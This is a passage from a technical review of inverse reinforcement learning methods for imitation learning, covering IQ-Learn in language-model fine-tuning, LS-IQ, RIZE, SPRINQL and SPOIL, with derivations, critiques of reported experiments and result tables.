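Fine-tuning a language model on example texts is a form of BC, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested IQ-Learn's penalty in this setting at a larger scale. They minimise E_E[−log π(a|s) + λr(s,a)²], so λ = 0 gives ordinary maximum-likelihood training. In offline training of T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model, they found that the penalty matched or improved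 task performance on mathematics problems, summarisation and translation, and made the output more varied. In English-to-German translation, the best λ on the development set raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Every λ they tried between 0.05 and 1 scored at least 33.7, so the exact strength of the penalty mattered little. Training texts rarely share a long beginning and then diverge, so a tabular model could reduce the penalty to zero for any policy. The gain must therefore come from how the network generalises. Two summarisation results also suggest this. On the smallest training sets, maximum likelihood overfitted badly while the penalised loss did not, and a plain entropy bonus did not give the same protection.

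The penalty added between 4% and 44% to the time for each update of the T5 models, whereas sampling new text for online training would have taken longer than the maximum-likelihood update. Online samples made the output more varied but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can't delete a token it has already written, so it can never return exactly to the expert's path. In a small artificial task where the learner could return, online IQ-Learn had a success rate more than 11% higher than the offline version. When they made returning impossible, the difference became much smaller.

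In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that, without a penalty and with γ = 1, IQ-Learn's objective on text is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. The same equivalence follows from the offline loss when its second term is removed. They then trained the fine-tuned model further, using as a reward its log-probabilities minus those of a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the new model to the fine-tuned one in 55% to 67% of comparisons across four models and three benchmarks, counting a tie as half. This second stage sampled new text from the model, so the improvement is an online result. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, also obtained an online improvement, by going back to a discriminator. After they fine-tuned a model on 4,000 demonstrations, training it on the discriminator's reward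 raised its win rate against the original model from 79% to 86%.

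## LS-IQ, RIZE and SPRINQL: controlling the implicit reward

IQ-Learn raises the implicit reward, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], on the expert's state-action pairs and lowers it on the learner's. Without a penalty, training could widen this gap indefinitely. Small rewards also add up to large Q-values; at γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 2 gives a Q-value of 200. The penalty on the implicit reward therefore largely determines whether training is stable. LS-IQ and RIZE change this penalty for online training, and SPRINQL adapts it to offline data of mixed quality.

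### A gap between IQ-Learn's theory and its code

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, found that IQ-Learn's derivation and its code for continuous actions use different penalties. The derivation penalises cE_E[r²], where c takes the place of 1/(4α) in the offline loss. This penalty covers only the expert's pairs, and with continuous actions it makes training unstable. The code instead penalises

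(c/2)E_E[r²] + (c/2)E_π[r²],

which also covers the learner's own pairs.

The change makes training more stable, but it breaks the step that lets IQ-Learn remove the policy from its objective. That step relies on the best policy for a given Q being proportional to exp Q. The new penalty contains an average over the learner's behaviour, so it depends directly on the policy. The policy that solves the inner problem now maximises the average of r + (c/2)r², plus entropy, instead of the average of r plus entropy.

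With c = ½, rewards of −2, 0 and 2 count as −1, 0 and 3. Their order stays the same, but the trade-offs between them change. Ignoring discounting, a reward of −2 followed by a reward of 2 used to total 0 and now totals 2. The policy proportional to exp Q is therefore no longer the exact solution. Offline IQ-Learn doesn't have this problem because it has no data from the learner to penalise.

### What the mixed penalty does

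For a fixed policy, the best implicit reward under the mixed penalty is

r(s,a) = (1/c)(d^E(s,a) − d^π(s,a))/(d^E(s,a) + d^π(s,a)),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The expert-only penalty has no such lower limit. In the two-state example, the learner sometimes takes the action (1, stay), which the expert never takes. The expert-only penalty puts no limit on how negative the reward for this pair can become. With c = ½, the mixed penalty gives it a reward of −2, and the two pairs that the expert does visit get about 0.12.

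Al-Hafez and colleagues show that the learner is now minimising the χ² divergence from the expert's occupancy to an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's, minus an entropy bonus. The mixture includes every state-action pair the expert visits, so the divergence is finite even when the learner visits none of them. The main text gives its upper bound as 1/2, but a proof in the appendix gives 1/(2c), which equals 1/2 only when c = 1. For c = 1/2, which corresponds to the usual definition of χ², the bound is 1.

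Completing the square gives another view of the same objective. Apart from the entropy term,

E_E[r] − E_π[r] − (c/2)(E_E[r²] + E_π[r²]) = 1/c − (c/2)(E_E[(r − 1/c)²] + E_π[(r + 1/c)²]).

Maximising the left side therefore pulls the implicit reward towards 1/c on the expert's pairs and towards −1/c on the learner's. Since r is Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], each squared term is the squared error of an ordinary Q-learning update with a fixed reward. This is almost the same as SQIL, which uses rewards of 1 and 0. The penalty strength c sets the scale of the rewards, and so the scale of Q.

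This also weakens one of the arguments for IQ-Learn over SQIL. Garg and colleagues objected that SQIL's training target shifts as the learner improves, but the same is true of IQ-Learn with the mixed penalty. Once the learner matches the expert, the two targets cancel out and the best reward is zero everywhere.

The mixed penalty needs rollouts because it includes E_π[r²]. The telescoping sum removes E_π[r] from the objective, but the squared rewards don't cancel.

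### Episodes that end early

Fixed rewards make it easy to see the problem with how IQ-Learn treats the end of an episode. It gives an absorbing state, such as the state after a robot has fallen over, a value of zero. Suppose c = ½ and γ = 0.99, and a simulated robot has strayed far from anything the expert did, so each step has a target reward of −2. If the robot stays upright but never gets back to the expert's states, its Q-value approaches −200. If it falls on the tenth step from now, its Q-value is about −19, and if it falls at once, −2. The learner therefore has a reason to fall as soon as possible.

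The DAC paper had already described this termination bias and its opposite, survival bias. SQIL's rewards are never negative, so ending an episode can only lose future reward, and a learner may put off reaching a goal that would end the episode.

LS-IQ corrects the value of the absorbing state. A state that gives the same reward r forever has a value of r / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards of 2 for the expert and −2 for the learner, LS-IQ sets the absorbing state's value to 200 when an expert's episode ends and −200 when the learner's does. The fall now has a Q-value of −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200, so the robot gains nothing by ending the episode.

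Al-Hafez and colleagues first tested the correction on a small task in which a point has to reach the centre of a square while avoiding an area that ends the episode. The learner reached the goal consistently with the corrected rule, but not with IQ-Learn's. On Humanoid, a version of LS-IQ without the correction failed to learn on some seeds. Its average Q-value for transitions that ended an episode was between −2 and −6, and in the failed runs the other transitions had Q-values close to this or lower. With the correction, the Q-value for transitions that ended an episode fell to −200, and the robot learned the task.

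Offline IQ-Learn should suffer less from this bias because its penalty pulls the expert's implicit rewards towards zero, and an absorbing state whose reward is always zero does have a value of zero.

### Clipping, fixed targets and extra critics

LS-IQ also clips its Q-learning targets to the range that correct Q-values can take, which is −200 to 200 if rewards lie between −2 and 2 and γ = 0.99. Because the entropy bonus has no such limits, LS-IQ leaves it out of Q and can learn it with a separate function, the entropy critic. In the Humanoid experiment, Q-values exploded when Al-Hafez and colleagues removed both the clipping and the absorbing-state correction, though some seeds still performed reasonably well.

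Another function, the regularisation critic, estimates the sum of future squared rewards. Adding it to Q with the right weight restores the correct policy update, which was missing from IQ-Learn's code.

Finally, LS-IQ pulls Q for every expert state-action pair directly towards a constant, its largest possible value (200 in the example above). An ordinary update instead pulls Q(s,a) towards 1/c + γV(s'), which determines the difference between successive values better than their overall level. This is a problem for walking and other cyclic tasks, where recordings usually stop at a time limit and never reach an absorbing state.

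Al-Hafez and colleagues say that this introduces a bias towards the expert data and that only intuition justifies it. The bias is large. Suppose the learner already matches the expert and Q is the same everywhere. The expert's half of the batch pulls Q towards 200, and the learner's half pulls it towards −2 + 0.99Q. Q settles at about 196, so the implicit reward is about 1.96. With ordinary targets, Q and the implicit reward would both be zero, as the χ² analysis requires. LS-IQ with fixed targets therefore does not minimise the divergence that motivated it.

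Fixing the targets helped most in the ablations, improving performance significantly, while the extra critics made little difference. IQ-Learn's code departs from its theory, but this seems to matter little in practice, possibly because r + (c/2)r² keeps rewards in the same order within the allowed range.

The main experiments trained every method online on five standard MuJoCo robots and a simulated Atlas humanoid that had to walk at the expert's speed. On the MuJoCo robots, the learner received 1, 5, 10 or 25 expert trajectories, and each experiment used five seeds. LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, its variant VAIL, SQIL and two versions of IQ-Learn. The IQ-Learn version that averages over the learner's rewards directly did poorly on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where robots often fall, which fits the termination-bias explanation. LS-IQ also had a small tuning advantage, because Al-Hafez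 and colleagues tuned its penalty and entropy weight on each environment but used published settings for the other methods on the MuJoCo robots.

LS-IQ can also learn without the expert's actions. It trains a model on its own rollouts to predict which action leads from one state to the next, then uses the model to fill in the missing actions. The returns were similar to those LS-IQ achieved with the expert's recorded actions.

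### RIZE: targets that move during training

LS-IQ keeps its two reward targets fixed throughout training. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, argue that this is too rigid, and let the targets change during training. Their penalty is

c(E_E[(r − λ_E)²] + E_π[(r − λ_π)²]),

where λ_E and λ_π start at 10 and 5. After each update of Q, λ_E moves towards the average implicit reward on the expert's pairs, and λ_π moves towards the average on the learner's. RIZE also learns the whole distribution of possible returns for each action and uses its mean as Q.

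Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that the implicit reward stays between the two targets. But their proof minimises the penalty alone and holds the targets fixed. For a fixed policy, the full objective gives

r = (d^E λ_E + d^π λ_π)/(d^E + d^π) + (d^E − d^π)/(2c(d^E + d^π)).

If the learner and the expert share no state-action pairs, the reward on every expert pair is λ_E + 1/(2c), or λ_E + 5 with the value of c that RIZE uses on most tasks. The target λ_E then rises to follow the reward, which raises the reward again. On the learner's pairs, the reward and its target lower each other in the same way. The gap between the expert's and the learner's rewards stays finite only if they share some state-action pairs.

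Slow target updates limit this drift. In a sensitivity test on Ant, Karimi and Ebadzadeh found that λ_π had to change very slowly because a higher learning rate destabilised training. A poor starting value for λ_π could also harm learning, whereas λ_E was robust to both its learning rate and its starting value. Adaptive targets therefore remove the need to tune the scale of the fixed rewards, but they add several other settings to tune.

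The starting values may also introduce a survival bias. If the learner matched the expert while the targets were still 10 and 5, every step would have a reward of 7.5. If the end of an episode has a value of zero, as in IQ-Learn, the learner then gains a lot of reward by prolonging the episode. This bias favors the desired behavior in walking tasks, where the robot has to stay upright.

RIZE needs rollouts, and all its reported experiments are online. Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested it on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with three or ten expert trajectories and five seeds. RIZE outperformed LS-IQ and SQIL, and only IQ-Learn came close. On Humanoid, only RIZE reached the expert's level, and it did so even with three trajectories. In the published version of the paper, Karimi and Ebadzadeh also report expert-level performance on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand.

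The Humanoid comparison is hard to interpret. Garg and colleagues reported near-expert returns for IQ-Learn on this task with one trajectory, so IQ-Learn's failure here may come from the settings or the implementation. One of the main comparisons also shows only the best quarter of episode returns, which hides bad runs. An ablation on Ant gives more direct evidence for the new penalty. When Karimi and Ebadzadeh fixed either target at zero, performance slowly declined during training and never stayed at the expert's level.

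### SPRINQL: pulling rewards towards a ranking

An offline learner has no rollouts for the second half of the mixed penalty. In *SPRINQL*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) instead control the implicit reward with supplementary data. They assume the recordings are already sorted by skill into several datasets, such as treatments by specialists, by experienced general practitioners and by less experienced ones. They use this ranking to decide in advance roughly what reward each recorded action should have.

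It first learns a reference reward r̄(s,a). For two trajectories from different datasets, the probability that the second is better is

exp R₂/(exp R₁ + exp R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̄ along the two trajectories. Training makes these probabilities agree with the ranking, and a second term keeps the reference rewards within each dataset close together. The average reference reward of a dataset, divided by the sum of these averages, then gives its weight w_i. Better datasets get higher weights.

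Let d^U be the weighted mixture of the datasets. SPRINQL starts from the objective

max over r, min over π, of E_U[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − αE_U[(r − r̄)²].

If there is only expert data and r̄ is zero, this is IQ-Learn with the expert-only penalty. With the inverse soft Bellman operator and the telescoping sum, and with π proportional to exp Q, the corresponding offline loss for discrete actions is

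E_U[−log π(a|s)] + αE_U[(r(s,a) − r̄(s,a))²].

The first term is BC on all the recordings, with more weight on the better ones. The second pulls the implicit reward towards the reference reward. In a tabular problem where each recorded state has only one recorded action, the second term has no effect on the policy, for the same reason as in IQ-Learn. The reference reward can change the policy only where the recordings contain different actions in the same state, or where a network generalises between similar states.

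### A concave substitute for the objective

The reference reward makes the objective harder to optimise. Hoang and colleagues show that the objective is still concave in Q for a fixed policy but need not be convex in the policy, and that the policy proportional to exp Q may not solve the inner problem. If the implicit reward is already above the reference, a policy with a lower soft value raises the reward further and increases the penalty, which lowers the objective that the inner problem minimises.

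Their remedy is to change the penalty. Writing W for γE[V(s')], the square expands to

(Q − r̄ − W)² = (Q − r̄)² + W² + 2(r̄ − Q)W.

SPRINQL replaces r̄ − Q in the last term with max(0, r̄ − Q). If all Q-values are at least zero, the new objective is a lower bound on the original. The best policy is again proportional to exp Q, and substituting it gives a function that is concave in Q for Q ≥ 0. The argument also needs W to be at least zero. With continuous actions, W can be negative even when Q is positive, because the entropy of a narrow distribution is negative.

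The lower bound can be very loose. It equals the original objective when Q never exceeds r̄, but Q adds up future rewards, while r̄ covers only one step. Suppose the reference reward is 1 at every step, γ = 0.99, and entropy is small enough to ignore. A Q-function that fits the reference exactly has Q = 100 and W = 99, so the original penalty is zero but the new one is 99² + 99² = 19,602. The new penalty is smallest when Q equals r̄ and the next state has a value of zero, which means largely ignoring future rewards. In long tasks, optimizing the concave objective is therefore quite different from keeping the implicit reward close to the reference.

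SPRINQL also adds a conservative term from offline reinforcement learning, which lowers Q for sampled actions to limit overestimation. Because the benchmarks have continuous actions, training alternates between updating Q and updating a separate policy network, as in IQ-Learn.

Convexity also matters when IQ-Learn is used to train several cooperating agents. In *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024) give each agent its own Q-function and combine the agents' values and rewards with mixing networks. They prove that the loss stays convex in the individual Q-functions if these networks are convex and non-decreasing.

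### SPRINQL's offline results

Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL offline on five MuJoCo robots and four tasks for a simulated Panda robot arm. They made the lower-quality datasets by adding noise to an expert's actions. On the MuJoCo robots, the learner had 1,000 expert transitions, 10,000 of medium quality and 25,000 of the lowest quality. For the arm, it had 100, 5,000 and 10,000. The scores below are means over five seeds, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and the expert gets 100.

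| Task | SPRINQL | DemoDICE | DWBC | BC on all the data | BC on expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 73.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 13.2 | −3.2 |
| Ant | 77.0 | 31.7 | 10.4 | 47.0 | 6.4 |
| Walker2d | 87.9 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 63.9 | 0.3 |
| Hopper | 70.0 | 18.7 | 66.0 | 22.6 | 8.3 |
| Humanoid | 82.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Panda arm, average | 68.2 | 6.6 | 41.7 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

SPRINQL did best on every task. On every MuJoCo robot, DemoDICE did worse than BC trained on all the data. Hoang and colleagues suggest that DemoDICE and DWBC rely on finding expert behaviour hidden in the supplementary data, and these datasets contained none. A discriminator that memorised the expert data could also explain DemoDICE's low scores.

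The way the datasets were made may favour methods that use all of them. If the noise averages out, the mean action in a low-quality recording is still close to the expert's. Real novices make systematic mistakes, which more data would not average away.

The experiments also directly compare offline IQ-Learn with BC, both trained only on expert data. Both failed on the MuJoCo robots, where IQ-Learn averaged −0.8 and BC 2.6. On the arm, IQ-Learn averaged 35.6 and BC 6.5. Most of this difference comes from the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target, where IQ-Learn scored 97.7 and BC 13.9. This supports IQ-Learn, but the BC baseline may be weak. DWBC, another form of BC, scored 93.4 on the same task, though it also had the supplementary data.

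### How much SPRINQL depends on the ranking

In the comparison with three datasets, SPRINQL had information that DemoDICE and DWBC lacked. Those two methods accept only one supplementary dataset, so Hoang and colleagues merged the two lower levels for them. A second test gave all the methods the same labels by using only the expert data and one supplementary dataset, with 25,000 transitions for each MuJoCo robot and 5,000 for each arm task.

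| Average score with two datasets | SPRINQL | DemoDICE | DWBC | Weighted BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 51.1 | 14.2 | 22.5 | 29.4 |
| Panda arm | 61.5 | 6.9 | 44.7 | 8.0 |

SPRINQL still had the best averages, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on a detailed ranking. But it no longer won on every task. On Hopper, it scored 39.1 while DWBC scored 87.0, and on Humanoid, its lead over weighted BC was much smaller than the variation between seeds.

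SPRINQL's MuJoCo average fell from 78.3 to 51.1. Hoang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of ranking, which makes the reference reward less accurate. But SPRINQL also had 10,000 fewer transitions for each MuJoCo robot in the second test. Merging the two lower datasets without discarding any data would show how much the ranking contributes.

In the ablations, removing the reward penalty, the matching term or the conservative term made SPRINQL perform worse. Without the matching term, SPRINQL is offline Q-learning on the reference reward, so the ranking alone does not account for its results. Using less lower-quality data also reduced performance, and training on Ant became unstable with 10,000 or 5,000 lower-quality transitions.

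None of these tests measured how SPRINQL performs with a wrong ranking. An error would affect both the reference reward and the weight of each dataset in the BC term, because the ranking determines both. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that SPRINQL needs large datasets with clearly identified levels of expertise. They also report that its recovered rewards rise with the true rewards, although the reference reward already contains some of that order because it is based on the ranking.

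## SPOIL: guarantees from assumptions about the environment

Most theory of offline imitation, including Foster and colleagues' guarantee for BC, assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) argue that this is often unrealistic, because human demonstrators can be inconsistent, change their habits or react to things the recorded state leaves out. Their method, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), relies on an assumption about Q-functions instead. Its guarantee holds for any expert, even one whose actions depend on the entire history so far.

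Another assumption has to replace the old one. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) constructs a one-step problem in which the expert nearly always takes an optimal action that the learner's policies cannot take. Those policies can take only one optimal action, and the expert takes it only once in every C examples. With N examples, an offline learner's shortfall is at least of order min(1, C log|Π|/N), where |Π| is the number of policies in the learner's class.

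### Q^π-realizability

Q^π-realizability means that a known class of functions contains the Q-function of every policy. These are ordinary Q-functions for the hidden reward, without an entropy bonus. In the linear version, the learner knows a list of d features φ(s,a) for each state-action pair, and every policy π has some weights θ^π such that

Q^π(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θ^π⟩ for all s and a,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The features are the same for all policies, and only the weights differ.

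Suppose, for example, that a task has two states with 1,000 actions in each. Action a in state s leads to state 2 with probability p(s,a) and otherwise to state 1, and the reward depends only on the state reached. Then

Q^π(s,a) = (1 − p(s,a))u₁ + p(s,a)u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the reward for reaching each state plus γ times its value under π. Two features, 1 − p and p, therefore describe all 2,000 state-action pairs under every policy. The expert can choose among the actions in any pattern, however complicated, without adding to the number of features.

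The example also shows how much information the assumption can give the learner, since knowing these features means knowing the transition probabilities. Features don't always provide that much, but the learner can still use them to work out which actions have similar consequences, even in states missing from the recorded data.

Using a richer function class doesn't necessarily help meet the condition, because SPOIL builds its policies from functions in the class. Enlarging the class creates new policies, and the class must contain their Q-functions too. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the condition as an implicit restriction on the environment's dynamics.

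### The algorithm

SPOIL uses the function

L(π,Q) = E_E[Q(s,a) − Σ π(b|s)Q(s,b)],

where the sum runs over all actions b. It measures how much higher Q is for the expert's actions than for the learner's, in the expert's states. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, says that L(π,Q^π) equals 1 − γ times the gap between the expert's return and the learner's.

In the original two-state example, the reward is again 1 for each step of staying in state 2. In state 1, the learner's Q-values are 1 for switching and 0.444 for staying. It switches with probability 0.8, so its average Q-value there is 0.889. The expert spends half its discounted time in state 1, so L is 0.5 × (1 − 0.889) = 0.056. This is half the gap between the returns of 1 and 0.889, as expected with γ = 0.5. The calculation uses only the expert's states because Q^π already includes the effect on the return of whatever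 the learner does elsewhere.

The learner can't calculate Q^π without the reward, but it knows a class that contains it. The largest value of L over that class is therefore an upper bound on the gap, and SPOIL looks for a policy that makes this bound small:

1. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Hold the policy fixed and choose the Q-function in the class that maximises the average of Q(s,a) − Σ π(b|s)Q(s,b) over the expert data. This is the critic update.
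3. Multiply the policy's probability for each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K rounds, then return one of the K policies at random.

SPOIL needs only the expert's state-action pairs, whereas ValueDICE and IQ-Learn also need the next states. In the linear case, the critic update subtracts the average features of the policy's actions from the average features of the expert's actions in the same states. The best weights point in the direction of this difference and have the greatest length allowed.

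A simple example has one state, two actions, and a single feature equal to 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, with weights between −1 and 1. The expert takes the first action 90% of the time. At the start g is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the critic sets the weight to 1. With η = 0.1, the probability of the first action rises for 22 rounds, to just over 0.90. Then g turns slightly negative, the critic sets the weight to −1, and the probability falls back to 0.89. It then alternates between these two values.

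### The two theorems

Both theorems assume a finite number |A| of actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and m state-action pairs drawn independently from the expert's occupancy. The shortfall in return is multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the linear case, let B_θ and B_φ be upper limits on the lengths of the weights and features. With K = 2 log|A|/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds and η = (1 − γ)√(2 log|A|/K), the expected shortfall is at most 5ε if m is of order

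(d/((1 − γ)²ε²)) log(B_θB_φ|A|/((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof also assumes that no Q-function available to the critic exceeds 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The linear assumption doesn't state this bound, so the theorem needs an extra condition, such as B_θB_φ ≤ 1/(1 − γ).

The general theorem includes the limit on Q in its assumption and uses the same K and η. The expected shortfall is of order ε if m is of order

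(log|A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴)) log(N/((1 − γ)ε)).

N is the covering number of the class, meaning the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within a small error (here 1/(√128 K^(3/2)|A| log|A|)). The critic must find the true maximum in every round, which is easy for linear functions but may be intractable for neural networks.

### Why the guarantee holds for any expert

In each state, step 3 is the exponential weights algorithm for repeated decisions. On average over many rounds, this algorithm does almost as well as any fixed set of action probabilities, for any sequence of Q-functions. This includes the expert's own probabilities, even if the learner has no access to them and cannot represent them. If the expert's behaviour depends on the past, it can be replaced in the argument by a memoryless policy with the same occupancy. The average of L(π,Q) over the rounds is therefore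 at most √(2 log|A|/K)/(1 − γ).

If this average is small, the policies' average shortfall in return is also small, up to sampling error. This is because the critic's Q-function scores at least as high on the data as the policy's true Q-function, whose score equals the shortfall apart from that error. The average shortfall is the expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from the K rounds.

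The sampling error has to be small for every policy that SPOIL might produce. A sum of K linear functions is still linear, so d numbers describe each policy however long training lasts. In the general case, the policy depends on K separate functions and the error grows like √(K/m). Since K is of order 1/ε², m has to be of order 1/ε⁴.

### Why this doesn't contradict the worst-case bounds

Li and Xu's lower bound, which BC nearly attains, comes from environments where a wrong action sends the learner over a cliff. In any one of these environments, a single feature that is 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one can satisfy the linear assumption. But this feature reveals the right action in the unrecorded states, and the environments were difficult because the learner didn't know it.

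Without such knowledge, the learner needs a separate feature for each state-action pair. The linear theorem then requires on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to reach a total return within ε of the expert's, where |S| is the number of states. BC needs far fewer, about |S|/((1 − γ)²ε), when the expert is deterministic. Moulin and colleagues therefore expect SPOIL to suit complex experts in simple environments, and BC to suit simple experts in complex environments.

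Assuming only that the class contains the expert's Q-function is not enough, as Moulin and colleagues suspected and Viano and colleagues later proved. They construct two-step problems with deterministic transitions and an optimal expert in which any offline learner needs a number of trajectories proportional to |S|/ε, even though the class contains just two functions. They also give a three-state example in which methods that derive their policies from Q-functions in the class, including SPOIL and IQ-Learn, have a shortfall of at least 0.25 even with unlimited data.

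In that example, two actions are equally good for the expert, which always takes the same one. A policy built from the expert's Q-function must take both equally often, and the other action leads to a state missing from the data. The learner's own Q-function would be lower for that action, because the learner has no data on how to act afterwards. Under SPOIL's assumption, the critic can represent this function. Viano and colleagues also prove a guarantee for SPOIL that requires only the expert's Q-function to be in the critic's class, if the expert is optimal and its states cover the environment well, but they don't consider this coverage easy to achieve in practice.

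### Linear SPOIL follows the gradient of the BC loss

Although it is derived differently, linear SPOIL is gradient descent on the BC loss with steps of constant length. Its policies have the form π(a|s) ∝ exp⟨φ(s,a), w⟩, where w is η times the sum of the critic's weights so far. For these policies, the gradient of the BC loss with respect to w is −g, and each round of SPOIL moves w a fixed distance in the direction of g. This equivalence follows from the two updates but is not a result in the paper.

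We can therefore read the linear theorem as a new guarantee for BC with a small policy class. When g is zero, L(π,Q) is zero for every linear Q, including Q^π, so the learner's return equals the expert's even if its actions are quite different from the expert's.

Moulin and colleagues give an example that illustrates this, although they use it to show a weakness in existing BC guarantees. It has one state and five actions with features −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is an unknown multiple of the feature. The expert takes each extreme action 47% of the time. Under a policy of the form above, the action probabilities can't both rise and fall as the feature increases, so the policy can't resemble the expert, and existing guarantees based on the distance between the two policies are loose. But the BC solution is the uniform policy, which has the same average feature as the expert and therefore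 the same return.

In the general case, L(π,Q) is the rate at which the likelihood of the expert's actions rises when the policy moves in the direction of Q. SPOIL then resembles boosting, which builds a predictor by adding one function at a time.

### The critic loss and IQ-Learn's

The analysis suggests training a critic network to minimise

E_E[Σ π(b|s)Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)],

with the policy held fixed. Moulin and colleagues show that removing the entropy bonus and the reward penalty from IQ-Learn's objective leaves exactly L.

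The methods then solve the problem in opposite orders. IQ-Learn finds the best policy for each Q-function and searches over Q, while SPOIL finds the worst Q-function for each policy and searches over policies. Without regularisation, IQ-Learn's order gives

max over Q of E_E[Q(s,a) − max over b of Q(s,b)],

which is never positive and reaches zero when Q is zero everywhere. That Q-function is optimal but says nothing about how to act, so IQ-Learn has to rely on regularisation. In SPOIL's order, any policy whose worst case is close to zero has nearly the expert's return.

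### Experiments

Moulin and colleagues first compared SPOIL with BC, training both offline, in a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. One expert was a linear softmax policy, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate it. Over ten seeds, SPOIL performed well with both experts, but BC did much worse with the neural network expert, even though BC's policy class contained that expert.

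This shows that a small class can be better than a large one that contains the expert, but it doesn't show that SPOIL is better than BC. Moulin and colleagues trained the BC network until it gave nearly all its probability to the recorded actions, which is a sign of overfitting when the expert is stochastic. BC with a linear softmax policy would have been a better comparison, since the second expert imitated a policy in that class.

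The second set of offline experiments used IQ-Learn's expert data for CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, again with ten seeds and the same subsampling. SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than BC. Moulin and colleagues plot the returns but don't tabulate them, and they compare the best policy each algorithm found, which hides any decline during training.

The neural version also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It takes one gradient step on the critic instead of finding the maximum, and Moulin and colleagues think their guarantee is unlikely to hold after this change. The policy update follows soft Q-learning with a fixed temperature. If the policy is the softmax of the current Q-values, each critic step is a gradient step on the BC loss, up to a constant factor. SPOIL's advantage over BC would then come from details such as network size (64 neurons per layer for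 SPOIL and 128 for BC) rather than from a better objective. IQ-Learn's similar performance would also suggest that its penalty contributed little on these tasks.

Viano and colleagues later compared the methods on four small control tasks, using ten expert trajectories, 50 seeds and an expert network with 64 neurons per layer. BC did well on all four tasks when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, but its returns fell as the learner's network shrank. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, their new method, but OVI is not offline because it queries the expert during the learner's rollouts.

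### Does the saddle point matter?

SPOIL searches for a saddle point, as GAIL and ValueDICE do, but under easier conditions. The data are fixed, L is linear in the action probabilities and in Q, and the critic reaches its maximum before each small policy step. The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so it holds even if the policy oscillates as in the one-state example. A saddle-point method can therefore have a guarantee, and instability in GAIL or ValueDICE must depend on more than the objective's saddle-point form.

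The practical case for a single minimisation still stands. With neural networks, SPOIL goes back to alternating approximate updates, and its experiments give no direct evidence that these are stable. In the linear case, the saddle point isn't necessary, since one can minimise the convex BC loss directly. The saddle-point form is mainly useful there for the proof, where the critic's maximum bounds the shortfall in return.

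## What reward can be read back from the learned function

A reward could be more useful than a policy because it might explain why the expert acts as it does. One could use it to train a different robot, or to predict what the expert would do if the environment changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, relate such predictions to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that rules describing people's past decisions stop working when government policy changes, because people then decide differently. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment therefore requires the expert's true reward, not just one that reproduces its past behaviour.

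Garg and colleagues present IQ-Learn as a way to recover rewards as well as policies. ValueDICE and DemoDICE also contain functions that act as rewards during training, but these measure something else.

### What the log ratios measure

ValueDICE's function ν gives an estimate, up to a constant, of log(d^E/d^π), which compares the expert with the current learner. In the earlier example, where the expert switched with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.9, the pseudo-reward was 0.75 for staying in state 1 and −0.06 for the other two state-action pairs. Staying had the highest pseudo-reward, even though the expert usually switches, because the learner stayed too rarely. Once the learner matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere and its logarithm is 0. A successful run of ValueDICE therefore ends with a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good if episodes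 have a fixed length.

DemoDICE's pseudo-reward, log(d^E/d^U), stays fixed during training but depends on the supplementary data. In the one-state example, the expert chooses the first action 90% of the time. If the recordings as a whole contain both actions equally often, the pseudo-rewards are 0.59 for the first action and −1.61 for the second. If instead half the recordings come from the expert and the other half always contain the first action, that action makes up 95% of the data and the pseudo-rewards become −0.05 and 0.69. The second action now has the higher pseudo-reward, although the expert hasn't changed. DemoDICE still works because it combines the pseudo-reward with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximised the pseudo-reward alone would always choose the second action.

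There is more reason to read IQ-Learn's implicit reward as a description of the expert, because the method includes a model of how the expert chooses. If the expert's policy is proportional to exp Q, an action it takes 88% of the time must have a Q-value about 2 higher than an alternative it takes 12% of the time. The probabilities therefore show how strongly the expert prefers one action to another in the same state, but not how it compares one state with another.

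### Many rewards for the same policy

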